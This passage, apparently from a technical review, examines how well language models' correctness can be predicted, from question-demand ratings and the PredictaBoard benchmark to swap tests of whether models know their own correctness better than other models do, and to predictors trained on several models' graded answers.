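How a model did on similar questions thus helps predict whether it will answer a new one correctly. The experiment doesn't show whether plain lookup would do as well, because the classifier learns how much weight to give each reference question. The choice of reference questions mattered surprisingly little. Random selection did about as well as methods that used clustering or factor analysis to look for representative questions.

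### Rating what a question demands

Embeddings mostly capture what a question is about, which can be a poor guide to how hard it is. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues instead describe a question by what it demands of whoever answers it, in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, April 2026). Their 2025 preprint of the same title has the same main results.

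GPT-4o rated each question on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above (very high demand), following a written rubric with examples for each level. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. In one well-known test of social understanding, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this could rate 4 on modeling other minds and 0 on quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

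The researchers intend each step up a scale to mean that about a tenth as many people can answer the question. Unlike difficulty in the Rasch model, the ratings don't depend on any language model's results.

The experiment covered 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The weakest model answered 10% of the questions correctly, and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, answered 84%. For each model, the researchers trained three assessors on its graded answers. The first was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and it took the 19 ratings as input. Another random forest used averaged word embeddings. The third was Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the text of the questions. These are the averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

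| Test questions from | Measure | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Familiar tasks | ECE | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| New tasks | AUROC | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| New tasks | ECE | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| New benchmarks | ECE | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

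On familiar tasks, an assessor that used 19 GPT-4o ratings of each question ranked questions as well as a fine-tuned Llama that read the questions themselves, and its probabilities were better calibrated. Training it took about 4 seconds per target model, compared with 300 hours on a single GPU for the Llama, although GPT-4o had to rate all the questions beforehand. On new benchmarks, the assessor that used ratings kept an AUROC of about 0.75, while the one that used word embeddings did worse than guessing.

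The design of the test may explain an AUROC below 0.5. Leaving out a benchmark on which a model does very well lowers the average success rate in the training data, so an assessor with no other information gives that benchmark's questions low scores. Leaving out a hard benchmark raises the average, so its questions get high scores. If the scores from all the benchmarks are ranked together, the easy questions rank below the hard ones.

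The advantage of demand ratings on new benchmarks varied widely between models. For the nine models that don't reason at length before answering, the ratings gave an AUROC 0.082 higher on average than the fine-tuned Llama did. For the six reasoning models, the average lead was only 0.024, and for o1 it was 0.006. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the weaker performance on the strongest models to a shortage of questions hard enough to make those models fail.

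Part of the signal comes from rather superficial properties of the question. An assessor given only three of the 19 numbers, for how unusual a question is, how long it takes and how easy it is to guess, still had an average AUROC of 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.644 on new benchmarks. The three numbers aren't essential, though, since an assessor without them reached 0.827 and 0.731. The other ratings evidently contain much of the same information, as longer and more unusual questions also tend to demand more reasoning.

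The researchers also pooled the results of all 15 models to train a single assessor, which received the ratings and an identifier for the target model. It had 15 times as much data as the separate assessors but performed about the same. This fits with the earlier experiment on reference questions. Other models' results help a lot when only 100 graded answers from a new model are available, but add almost nothing when there are more than 10,000. For predictors that see only the question, the main benefit of pooling seems to be that fewer answers need grading.

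### Many models on one benchmark

Assessors look much less impressive in *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing them. It supplies the graded answers of 41 models to 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For 38 of the models, it also has results on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, as a test on unfamiliar material. Each entry pairs a target model with an assessor. The assessor isn't allowed to use the model's answers, so the model doesn't have to produce answers that are likely to be wrong, and a persuasive wrong answer can't affect the assessor's prediction.

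As a baseline, the researchers described the questions in four ways, ranging from word counts to OpenAI's embeddings, and trained three kinds of classifier on each description. With 41 target models, this gave 492 pairs of classifier and target model. Most pairs had an AUROC close to 0.5 on MMLU-Pro, and a few reached about 0.7. Results were even lower on BIG-Bench Hard, and different pairs did best.

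PredictaBoard also measures how useful an assessor is in practice. Suppose a user can accept errors in at most 20% of the answers. The user raises the threshold for acceptance until the model's accuracy on the remaining questions reaches 80%, and the score is the share of questions that remain. The best pairs of model and assessor did well at this level, but it is not very demanding, because the most accurate model answered 75% of all the questions correctly. When the limit was 10% or 5%, the share fell drastically.

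The mix of questions probably explains much of why assessors reached 0.84 in the study with demand ratings and at best about 0.7 in PredictaBoard. In the experiments with demand ratings, GPT-4o answered 98.9% of the questions correctly on a benchmark of date arithmetic and 27.2% on one about chemistry. On a test made up half of each, an assessor that based its predictions only on which benchmark a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.88. Knowing the source is less useful on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects but whose questions share a format and a general level. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o was a target model in both studies, and its AUROC from demand ratings was 0.882, well above anything in PredictaBoard.

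An assessor's AUROC therefore depends heavily on how varied the questions are. An assessor can get a high AUROC on a mixed collection by telling easy benchmarks from hard ones, but that helps little on a benchmark it has never seen.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also fine-tuned small language models to predict the target models' results. These were not competitive with the classifiers on embeddings, and the researchers left them out of the main results. The fine-tuned Llama in the other study did beat embeddings, but it had 8 billion parameters and was compared with averaged word embeddings, a much older technique than OpenAI's embeddings. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that having a language model read the question does not guarantee a better assessor.

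Some target models were also easier to predict than others. The assessors with the highest AUROC were all for accurate models. On a variant of the Brier score that adjusts for differences in accuracy, no assessor for a weak model did better than a constant prediction equal to that model's accuracy. A weak model probably guesses on many multiple-choice questions, and the question doesn't indicate which guesses will be correct.

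### What the question cannot reveal

Lucky guesses limit how well any assessor can predict correctness. Suppose a target model always answers half of a set of four-option questions correctly and guesses at random on the rest. Even an assessor that perfectly separated the two halves would have an AUROC of 0.9, because one in five of the correct answers would be a lucky guess. A predictor that received the chosen option and could identify the correct one could reach 1.

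Randomness in the model's answers has a similar effect. If a model gets a question right on two attempts out of three, the best an assessor can do is output two thirds for every attempt, which doesn't separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

If the model always gives the same answer to a question, its success is in principle predictable from the question alone. In practice, the assessor has only a rough description of the question. Two questions with the same 19 demand ratings get the same probability, even if the target model has learned the fact behind only one of them. In terms of the extended Rasch model, an assessor can learn the shared difficulty b and the average of δ over a topic or type of question. For example, it can learn that a model is poor at chemistry, but not that the model has one particular boiling point wrong, unless the training data contained nearly the same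 question.

The best pair in PredictaBoard at the 20% error limit, a version of GPT-4o with a classifier on OpenAI's embeddings, makes mistakes of this kind. Pacchiardi and colleagues examined the five right answers that the assessor had rated least likely to be right, and the five wrong answers that it had rated most likely to be right. The right answers were to very long questions, many of them about law or engineering. In one, the task is to predict whether an appeals court will reverse the conviction of a Detroit drugstore owner who carried his cash receipts into Canada every week without reporting them. GPT-4o answered correctly, though the assessor had given it a 35% chance. The wrong answers were to short questions, many of which looked straightforward.

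These estimates were reasonable for each type of question but wrong in the particular case. PredictaBoard's rules also allow an assessor to use the target model's hidden states for the question, which might show whether the model has learned the relevant fact, but none of the 492 baseline pairs uses them.

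## Do models predict their own correctness better than other models do?

The standard way to look for privileged access is the swap test. Researchers take two models of similar ability and choose one as the target. They fine-tune both on identical data about the target and compare how well each predicts the target on new cases. Then they repeat the experiment with the other model as the target.

Both models are trained on the same data, so neither has an advantage in answer history. Swapping which model is the target accounts for differences in ability. A model that is the better predictor overall will win both rounds, whereas privileged access should help each model win the round in which it is the target.

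Kadavath and colleagues (2022) similarly paired each of two models with each of two answer histories. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) used the comparison to test introspection, which they define as a model's access to facts about itself that don't follow from its training data. They tested behavior in general rather than correctness.

### Predicting behavior

In a typical question from their experiments, the researchers asked a model what the second character of its answer would be if it were asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If the model would write "Togo", it had to say "o" without first writing out the country or any reasoning. Other questions were whether the model would give an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers trained each predictor on 30,000 such examples and tested it on six datasets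 that were not in the training data.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behavior with only 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Across these two comparisons, self-prediction was more accurate by an average of about 15 percentage points. For the older GPT-3.5, the lead was just 0.8 points. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

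The models also seemed to have access to how likely their various answers were. If a model is asked to name an animal and says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character of its answer 70% of the time. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, not these percentages, but training Llama on its own behavior still cut its average calibration error on a task of this kind from 23.0 to 8.7. Training for cross-prediction cut the error only to 21.3.

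Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts its own behavior by self-simulation, meaning that it internally computes what it would write and then reads off the property it was asked about. Another of their results is consistent with this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 samples of a different model's behavior, which changed how GPT-4o itself behaved. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%, although it had never been trained on questions about the new behavior. But the models failed when a prediction seemed to require simulating a long output, such as when they had to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write.

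*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) found that neither Qwen3-8B nor Llama 3.1 8B predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. The task was to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's response. In one example from the paper, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the function's parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Qwen and Llama were each trained to make these predictions about both themselves and each other, with 23,944 training examples about each target model and about 1,400 to 1,500 test cases.

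Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well as the trained models or slightly better, even though it had no training on either target and saw only the transcript. An outside reader can evidently predict much of an edit's effect from the text. The second character of an invented answer is much harder for an outside reader to guess, so privileged access can make a larger difference there.

The evidence conflicts even on narrower tasks. Several groups have tested whether a model can tell that a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, changed its answer. Karvonen and colleagues report that Binder's group found no self-advantage on this task, but that Belinda Li's group found one using the same two models as Karvonen's group. Karvonen's group suggests that the effect may be fragile, or that a model may have to learn the target's general habits before it can learn to use any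 private signal, which would take more data when the task is more varied.

Self-simulation can show what a model would answer, but not whether that answer is correct. It could still help predict correctness by showing how uncertain the model is, since models are more often wrong when they give several answers similar probabilities. So a model's advantage in predicting its own correctness would probably be smaller than the 15 points Binder and colleagues found for these kinds of behavior, even if the mechanism were the same.

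### Swap tests on graded answers

Xiao and colleagues ran swap tests on correctness with questions from MMLU. They used two pairs of models, Qwen2.5-72B with Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B with Llama 3.1 8B. In one version of the test, the predictor received the question and the target model's full response, and in the other only the question. They trained the predictors on close to 10,000 graded answers and tested them on about 3,500 more.

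When both models were shown Llama 3.1 8B's answers, Qwen2.5-7B predicted whether they were correct better than Llama did, with an AUROC of 0.804 against 0.775. Xiao and colleagues attributed this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which let it recognize more wrong answers. Qwen answered 72% of the questions correctly and Llama 66%. When the researchers removed the answers to eliminate this advantage, the two models predicted Llama's correctness with nearly the same accuracy, 69.0% for Qwen and 69.4% for Llama. They concluded that Llama had no useful private information.

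Labeling every answer correct would already score about 66%, so AUROC is more informative, but the individual figures are easy to misread. The smaller pair's AUROCs without any fine-tuning are a good example:

| Predictor model | Target: Qwen2.5-7B | Target: Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.565 | 0.520 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.656 | 0.668 |

Llama predicts Qwen's correctness far better than Qwen does, which looks like clear evidence against self-knowledge. But untrained Qwen is a poor predictor of both targets. What matters is whether each model does better on itself than one would expect from how good it is as a predictor and how easy it is as a target. To find out, one subtracts the averages of the cell's row and column and adds back the average of the whole grid:

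residual = cell − row average − column average + overall average.

Qwen's residual on itself is 0.565 − 0.5425 − 0.6105 + 0.6023, or about +0.014. Llama's residual on itself is the same, as it must be in a two-by-two grid. This table therefore shows an advantage for self-prediction, despite Qwen's poor scores.

With only two models, a shortcut is to compare the mean of the two self-predictions with the mean of the two cross-predictions, which also worked for the two models of Kadavath and colleagues. Here the means are 0.617 for self-prediction and 0.588 for cross-prediction.

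Applying the same method to the fine-tuned predictors gives these averages:

| Pair of models | Answer shown | Self-prediction | Cross-prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B | No | 0.755 | 0.743 | +0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B | No | 0.729 | 0.720 | +0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | No | 0.738 | 0.733 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B | Yes | 0.813 | 0.830 | −0.017 |
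| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 0.783 | 0.797 | −0.014 |

These averages are plain means of the AUROCs that Xiao and colleagues published, and the paper doesn't report them. They have no error bars, which matters because the differences are small. With 3,500 test questions, a single AUROC near 0.73 has a standard error of roughly 0.009 from the choice of questions alone. Two predictors tested on the same questions can be compared more precisely, but fine-tuning adds its own randomness. The first version of the paper has slightly different figures for the smaller pair without the answer. Those average 0.724 and 0.720, a lead of 0.004 instead of 0.009. The paper also has two results for Qwen2.5-7B predicting its own correctness from the question alone, with accuracies of 72.8% and 73.7%. That gap is wider than the one between Qwen and Llama when predicting Llama's correctness.

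Still, self-prediction leads in all three of Xiao and colleagues' comparisons that withhold the answer. Kadavath and colleagues' experiment, which also withheld it, gave a lead of about 0.013 by the same calculation. None of these results is convincing alone, and the three from Xiao and colleagues are far from independent because they share questions and models. Together, the four results are weak evidence for a real but very small self-advantage. When the predictor sees the answer, self-prediction does worse for both pairs.

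Xiao and colleagues also had five models predict their own correctness and one another's without fine-tuning, which gives a grid of 25 AUROCs with the self-predictions on the diagonal. After subtracting the row and column averages, the mean residual on the diagonal is about −0.007. This slightly understates the gap between self-prediction and cross-prediction because the averages include the diagonal cells. If self-prediction adds s to every diagonal cell of a k by k grid, the mean diagonal residual is s(1 − 1/k), so with five models −0.007 corresponds to a gap of about −0.009. The grid therefore shows no sign of a self-advantage, and it is a better guide to what models can do without training than the untrained pair above because it covers more models.

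### The handicap of grading one's own answer

Overconfidence might explain why a model would be worse at judging its own answers than another model's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open models how confident they were that a proposed answer to a question was correct. They presented the answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message.

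Models assigned higher confidence to the same answer when it was presented as their own. On MMLU, P(True) was 15.8 percentage points higher on average, and confidence on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high" was 26.8 points higher. The differences for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were 7.6 and 22.2 points. The extra confidence was mostly unwarranted, since the expected calibration error (ECE) of P(True) in the open models rose by 0.098. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model for its confidence, which requires no retraining.

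The researchers call the effect ownership bias, but the models had not necessarily chosen the answers. For each question, the researchers presented all four options, one at a time, as the model's own reply and as coming from the user. A model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the total averaged between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's replies, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. The experiment therefore measures how attributing an answer to the model rather than the user affects the model's confidence, separately from whether the model would have given that answer.

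A bias of this kind explains little of the deficit in the swap tests. If a model's confidence rises by the same amount for right and wrong answers, its AUROC doesn't change. The rise that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found wasn't uniform. Confidence in some wrong answers went from almost zero to as much as 60%, which could harm the ranking too, but they don't report AUROC. Xiao and colleagues also present the answer as a text to grade, under the name of the model that wrote it, rather than as the predictor's own earlier reply. Fine-tuning appears to have removed any general overconfidence, since in the smaller pair the ECE with the answer shown was between 0.019 and 0.024 for every combination of predictor and target.

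A more likely cause is that a model makes the same mistakes when it answers and when it grades its answers. If it has learned something false, it will probably mark an answer that repeats the error as correct. A second model, such as one of Tan and colleagues' verifiers, can catch some of these errors.

A model can be worse at grading its own answers than an equally accurate model is. Suppose models A and B each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. They fail together on 20, always with the same wrong answer. Each model then grades A's answers by working out its own answer and accepting A's if the two match. A accepts everything, so its AUROC is 0.5. B accepts 60 of A's 70 right answers and 20 of its 30 wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.6, even though B has no access to A's internals. Real models also have degrees of confidence, so the actual disadvantage will be smaller.

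The results for the smaller pair fit this account. Qwen2.5-7B was clearly better than Llama 3.1 8B at judging Llama's answers, as one would expect of the more knowledgeable model. It should also have been better at judging its own answers, but the two models were about equal on these, with AUROCs of 0.791 and 0.790.

A swap test that includes the answer thus measures the combined effect of privileged access, which would help the target model, and the model's false beliefs, which hurt it. The negative differences show that the false beliefs outweigh any privileged access, but not that there is none. This may be all that matters to someone choosing a predictor. The test without the answer measures privileged access more cleanly because there is nothing to grade, and self-prediction did slightly better in that test.

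### Whether fine-tuning hides self-knowledge

Fine-tuning could distort the comparison because it changes the target model, so the model that makes the predictions is not quite the one that wrote the answers. Binder and colleagues avoided this by training the second model on the fine-tuned target's behavior. In the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, the answers came from the original model, but the change was probably slight because they left the original weights fixed and trained only a small number of added ones to output a single "yes" or "no".

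Fine-tuning might also be too brief for a model to learn to use any privileged information it has about itself. Before training, the models in *Looking Inward* predicted their own behavior about as poorly as a baseline that always guesses the most common answer, and any privileged access they had became useful only after training.

Xiao and colleagues respond to such doubts with results from untrained models. They report that, with or without training, a model predicts its own correctness no better than an unrelated model predicts it. This is a fair answer to the worry that fine-tuning destroys self-knowledge. If it did, untrained models should show a self-advantage. The five models in the grid show none, although the untrained pair of Qwen and Llama does. The results are weak evidence against the worry about too little training, because an untrained model may be unable to use information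 that it has.

Another of their experiments suggests that the standard training was short. A predictor built on Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.857 after one pass over Llama 3.1 8B's graded answers, and 0.894 when the researchers trained it until it began to overfit. They didn't try this with a swapped pair, so it is unknown whether longer training would help self-prediction more than cross-prediction. Karvonen and colleagues used 23,944 examples, more than twice as many as in the standard training, and still found no advantage for self-prediction, but their task was different.

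Xiao and colleagues also argue that self-knowledge is implausible because the settings under which a model runs affect which questions it gets right, and the model has no obvious way of detecting them. Compressing Llama 3.1 8B to 4-bit numbers changed its accuracy on MMLU by less than a percentage point, but changed whether its answer was correct on 20.0% of the questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, raising the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, from 0 to 0.7 changed whether the answer was correct on 8.7% of questions.

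This is a good argument against the idea that a model could remember from training what it can answer, but a weaker one against privileged access through hidden states. A compressed model computes its hidden states with the compressed weights, so they can reflect the effects of compression. Random variation from temperature, however, limits how well both the model itself and outside observers can predict its correctness.

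### A narrower claim

The first version of the paper, from September 2025, made stronger claims than the version published in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. In the original abstract, Xiao and colleagues wrote that the assumption of privileged information "does not hold" and that language models have little self-knowledge for predicting correctness. They dropped both statements from the ICML abstract but kept the finding that a model generally predicts its own correctness no better than an unrelated model does. They also replaced "Model-Agnostic" with "Cross-Model" in the title. A summary for lay readers describes the assumption of special insight as "largely false" and limits the finding to "several settings we test".

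The narrower wording fits the data better, but the new abstract still describes reliable confidence estimation as a skill that doesn't rely on introspection. That is reasonable for practical purposes, since an advantage of 0.01 in AUROC is smaller than the gain from using a more knowledgeable predictor model. However, it goes beyond the evidence as a claim about what models can know about themselves. These tests average over all questions, and two models are right or wrong together on most of them, which could hide a larger advantage on the rest.

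## Training one predictor on the answers of eight models

Because the self-advantage is only about 0.01 in AUROC, one predictor can serve many target models with very little loss in performance. Training on several models' answers may also improve its predictions, because one model's graded answers can indicate which questions are hard for the others. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training a generalized correctness model (GCM) on the combined answer histories of eight models and comparing it with eight specific correctness models (SCMs), each trained on the history of a single model.

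### How the predictor is built

The eight target models were Qwen2.5 in four sizes from 3 to 72 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Each answered the same MMLU questions in free-form text averaging 198 tokens, or about a paragraph. Another language model graded the responses against the correct answers. The researchers collected a second set of histories from TriviaQA in the same way.

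Each training example follows a template. The first line names the target model and sets the task of grading its responses. The question and the response come next, followed by an instruction to reply "yes" or "no" depending on whether the response is correct, and then the right reply. The predictor is trained only on this last word, so it learns to grade responses but gets no practice in answering questions. To score a new response, the researchers leave the reply blank and take the probability that the predictor assigns to "yes".

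Both kinds of predictor start from Qwen3-8B. As in their swap tests, the researchers used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and went through the data once in batches of 16. They used 70% of the questions for training, 25% for testing and 5% for correcting the probabilities afterwards. An SCM therefore had about 10,000 training examples and the GCM about 80,000, though these covered the same 10,000 questions.

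All eight models' answers to a question were kept on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the GCM could have learned the correct option from one model's graded answer and used it to predict whether another model's answer was correct.

The resulting predictor looks a lot like a reward model, which developers use to score responses when they train a language model. But a reward model's input deliberately omits which model wrote the response, so that a response doesn't score higher just because it comes from a model that is usually right. A correctness predictor can legitimately use that model's track record as evidence.

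Xiao and colleagues argue that the difference matters most when the predictor model can't judge the answer itself, as with extremely hard mathematics. A reward model would then have to guess, while a GCM could still use what it has learned about how models do on such questions. They report that a GCM given only the question is 22 percentage points more accurate than chance. This comparison is generous because it sets chance at 50%. The target model in that test, Llama 3.1 8B, answers about 66% of the questions correctly, so the GCM is only about 6 points more accurate than labeling every answer correct. A reward model trained on right and wrong answers could also learn which questions are hard, so the main extra information a GCM has is the target model's name.

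### Familiar and unfamiliar target models

The GCM had a higher AUROC than the SCM for every target model on both datasets (the researchers trained a separate GCM for each):

| Target model | MMLU, SCM | MMLU, GCM | TriviaQA, SCM | TriviaQA, GCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.864 | 0.894 | 0.912 | 0.944 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.848 | 0.878 | 0.888 | 0.924 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.835 | 0.867 | 0.888 | 0.928 |
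| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.857 | 0.890 | 0.896 | 0.905 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.811 | 0.865 | 0.844 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.865 | 0.912 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.803 | 0.849 | 0.800 | 0.819 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.776 | 0.840 | 0.861 | 0.891 |
| Average | 0.825 | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.901 |

Accuracy rose by an average of about two percentage points on each dataset, and the only decline was a small one for Llama 3 70B on TriviaQA. Calibration hardly changed, because both kinds of predictor had an average ECE below 0.03.

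On MMLU, the gain was between 0.030 and 0.033 for the four models of up to 8 billion parameters, and between 0.038 and 0.064 for the larger ones. This may be because more accurate models make fewer mistakes for a predictor to learn from. Gemma's history contains roughly 2,100 errors in 10,000 examples, compared with 3,400 for Llama 3.1 8B, and the errors of weaker models could supply some of the missing examples. On TriviaQA, however, the gains show no such pattern with model size.

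The researchers tested the GCM on MMLU answers from Phi-3-mini, a held-out model, with no Phi models in the training pool. The GCM reached an AUROC of 0.876, while an SCM trained on about 10,000 of Phi-3-mini's own graded answers reached 0.853. The GCM was also better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.017 against 0.026. On Qwen3-32B, the other held-out model, the two predictors had nearly equal AUROCs of 0.877 and 0.876, but this was an easier test because the pool included Qwen3-8B.

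The GCM had no record of Phi's performance, so it had to rely on how hard the questions are for models in general, its own knowledge and the wording of the answers. The SCM could also learn where Phi is unusually weak, but this helped less than the GCM's additional training on other models' answers.

Predictors of this kind also transfer between the frontier models of 2026. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal et al., 2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model on 32,419 responses from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. On new questions, the predictor's AUROC was 0.862 for the same seven models and averaged 0.814 for thirteen others. It was 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the predictor was trained. The probabilities transferred less well than the ranking. On four open models from outside the training data, the ECE was 0.259, though using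 100 graded answers from each model reduced it to 0.058.

Xiao and colleagues also measured how well the GCM works for deciding when a model should abstain. When at most 5% of the answers given were allowed to be wrong, Llama 3 70B's coverage (the share of questions it answers) was 30.0% higher with the GCM than with the model's own P(True), and 10.8% higher than with an SCM. The comparison with the SCM is more informative, because P(True) ranked this model's MMLU answers little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.584.

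### New kinds of questions

The GCM transferred less well to a new dataset than to a new target model. When applied to Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA, the GCM trained on MMLU ranked them as well as an SCM trained on TriviaQA did, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895. But it was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.105 against 0.023, and less accurate, at 82.8% against 84.4%.

This kind of failure can be repaired. The researchers used 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 graded answers, to fit a smooth curve that converts the GCM's output into the observed share of correct answers. The ECE fell to 0.031 and accuracy rose to 84.4%, with no change in AUROC.

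Probes can fail much worse when the questions change. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes probes trained on TruthfulQA that did worse than guessing on HaluEval, a test of detecting made-up content, with an AUC between 0.18 and 0.47. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the hidden states did contain the information. Training on several datasets improved transfer for all five instruction-tuned models in the study (by 31 points on SciQ for Qwen2-7B) but did little for older GPT-2 models.

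A GCM may transfer better because it can use Qwen3-8B's knowledge of the subject, which is as useful for trivia as for exam questions. When Xiao and colleagues trained one GCM on both MMLU and TriviaQA, its AUROC rose slightly, by 0.005 to 0.011 on each dataset, measured on the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma. Calibration for Llama on TriviaQA got worse, with ECE rising from 0.029 to 0.046. The joint GCM had twice as much training data, so the AUROC gain may not be due to the data being more varied.

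Training on similar material may matter more than training on the exact benchmark. Hayes and colleagues left five of their 20 benchmarks out of training at a time, and the AUROC averaged 0.875 on the omitted benchmarks, compared with 0.877 on the rest. Leaving out a whole domain hurt performance more, and recalibration restored the probabilities but not the ranking of answers.

The published version of the GCM work adds a third dataset, Spider, which is further from ordinary question answering. The target model receives a question and a description of a database, and must write a query in the database language SQL. The GCM for Spider had only six target models, because the researchers left out the largest ones to save time. Xiao and colleagues count Spider as part of the evidence for their conclusion that estimating confidence is a skill that carries over between models. They graded the queries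 by exact match with a reference, so a predictor may partly learn which queries follow the reference's conventions.

### What the GCM does better

To separate the sources of signal, Xiao and colleagues also trained both kinds of predictor on the question alone and on the question with the letter of the chosen option. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU:

| Input | AUROC, SCM | AUROC, GCM | Accuracy, SCM | Accuracy, GCM |
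|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 | 70.4% | 72.0% |
| Question and letter | 0.810 | 0.852 | 74.5% | 78.9% |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 | 79.2% | 82.0% |

Adding the letter, which lets the predictor model use its own knowledge of the subject, raised the AUROC by 0.075 for the SCM and 0.071 for the GCM. Adding the full response, with its wording and reasoning, raised it by another 0.047 for the SCM and 0.038 for the GCM.

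When the SCM and GCM see only the question, they have no answer to grade, so the GCM's lead of 0.046 must come from a better estimate of which questions Llama gets wrong. Seven of the eight histories in the pool come from other models, and these help only to the extent that those models get the same questions wrong. The lead is 0.042 when the predictors receive the answer letter and 0.033 when they receive the full response, so a better estimate of how hard each question is across models could account for the whole advantage.

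Xiao and colleagues draw a different conclusion because they look at accuracy. Adding the letter increases the GCM's lead from 1.6 to 4.4 points, and they infer that strategies for applying knowledge generalize especially well across models. But accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses 50%. Llama answers about two thirds of the questions correctly, so a predictor given only the question will seldom predict a probability below 50%, and better estimates of difficulty may barely change its accuracy.

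AUROC gains get harder as the score approaches 1, so raw gains from different starting points are hard to compare. As a share of the remaining distance to 1, pooling closed 17% of the gap when the predictor saw only the question, 22% when it also saw the answer letter and 23% when it saw the full response. Pooling may therefore have slightly improved the grading of answers too, but most of the benefit still seems to be present before the predictor sees an answer.

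### Removing the model's name

To find out how much the GCM relies on the target model's name, the researchers trained one without the name. They used the version that receives only the question and the letter, which was sensible because the style of a full response might reveal which model wrote it.

The AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.847, which may be due to chance, and remained well above the SCM's 0.810. Almost all of the GCM's advantage in ranking Llama's answers therefore does not depend on identifying them as Llama's. In their lay summary, Xiao and colleagues describe the GCM as learning the correctness patterns of specific models as well as general ones, but this experiment offers little support for the claim about specific models.

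Accuracy dropped by more, from 78.9% to 76.3%, and it isn't entirely clear why. Under the Rasch model, a predictor that isn't given the name will set its probabilities too high for the weaker models, some of them past 50%, without changing their order. That would lower accuracy, but it should also make the calibration worse, and the ECE was 0.034 with and without the name.

Five of the eight target models are Qwens, which probably share many weaknesses, so a model's name could matter more in a more varied pool. When Hayes and colleagues removed only the model's name, their AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.850, and removing the benchmark's name as well lowered it to 0.813. They computed AUROC over the answers of several target models together, so the model's name can help simply by separating accurate models from less accurate ones.

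### How much is just longer training

A predictor trained on eight histories also trains for longer. Xiao and colleagues gave one GCM as many training steps as eight SCMs combined. This is a fair comparison of total training for someone who needs predictors for all eight models. But it makes the GCM's advantage harder to explain, because the GCM was updated about 5,000 times and each SCM only about 600 times.

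The researchers checked this by training both predictors for Llama 3.1 8B until they began to overfit, meaning that their errors on data outside the training set started to rise:

| Training | AUROC, SCM | AUROC, GCM | GCM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the data | 0.857 | 0.890 | 0.033 |
| Until overfitting | 0.894 | 0.912 | 0.018 |

The GCM still wins, as Xiao and colleagues emphasize, but longer training alone lifted the SCM slightly above the GCM from the main experiment and removed a little under half of the GCM's lead. The lead in accuracy shrank less, from 2.8 to 2.3 points. The average gain of 0.041 on MMLU is therefore probably too high an estimate of what other models' answers contribute. The size of the overestimate is hard to judge from one target model, especially since Llama's gain was among the smaller ones to begin with.

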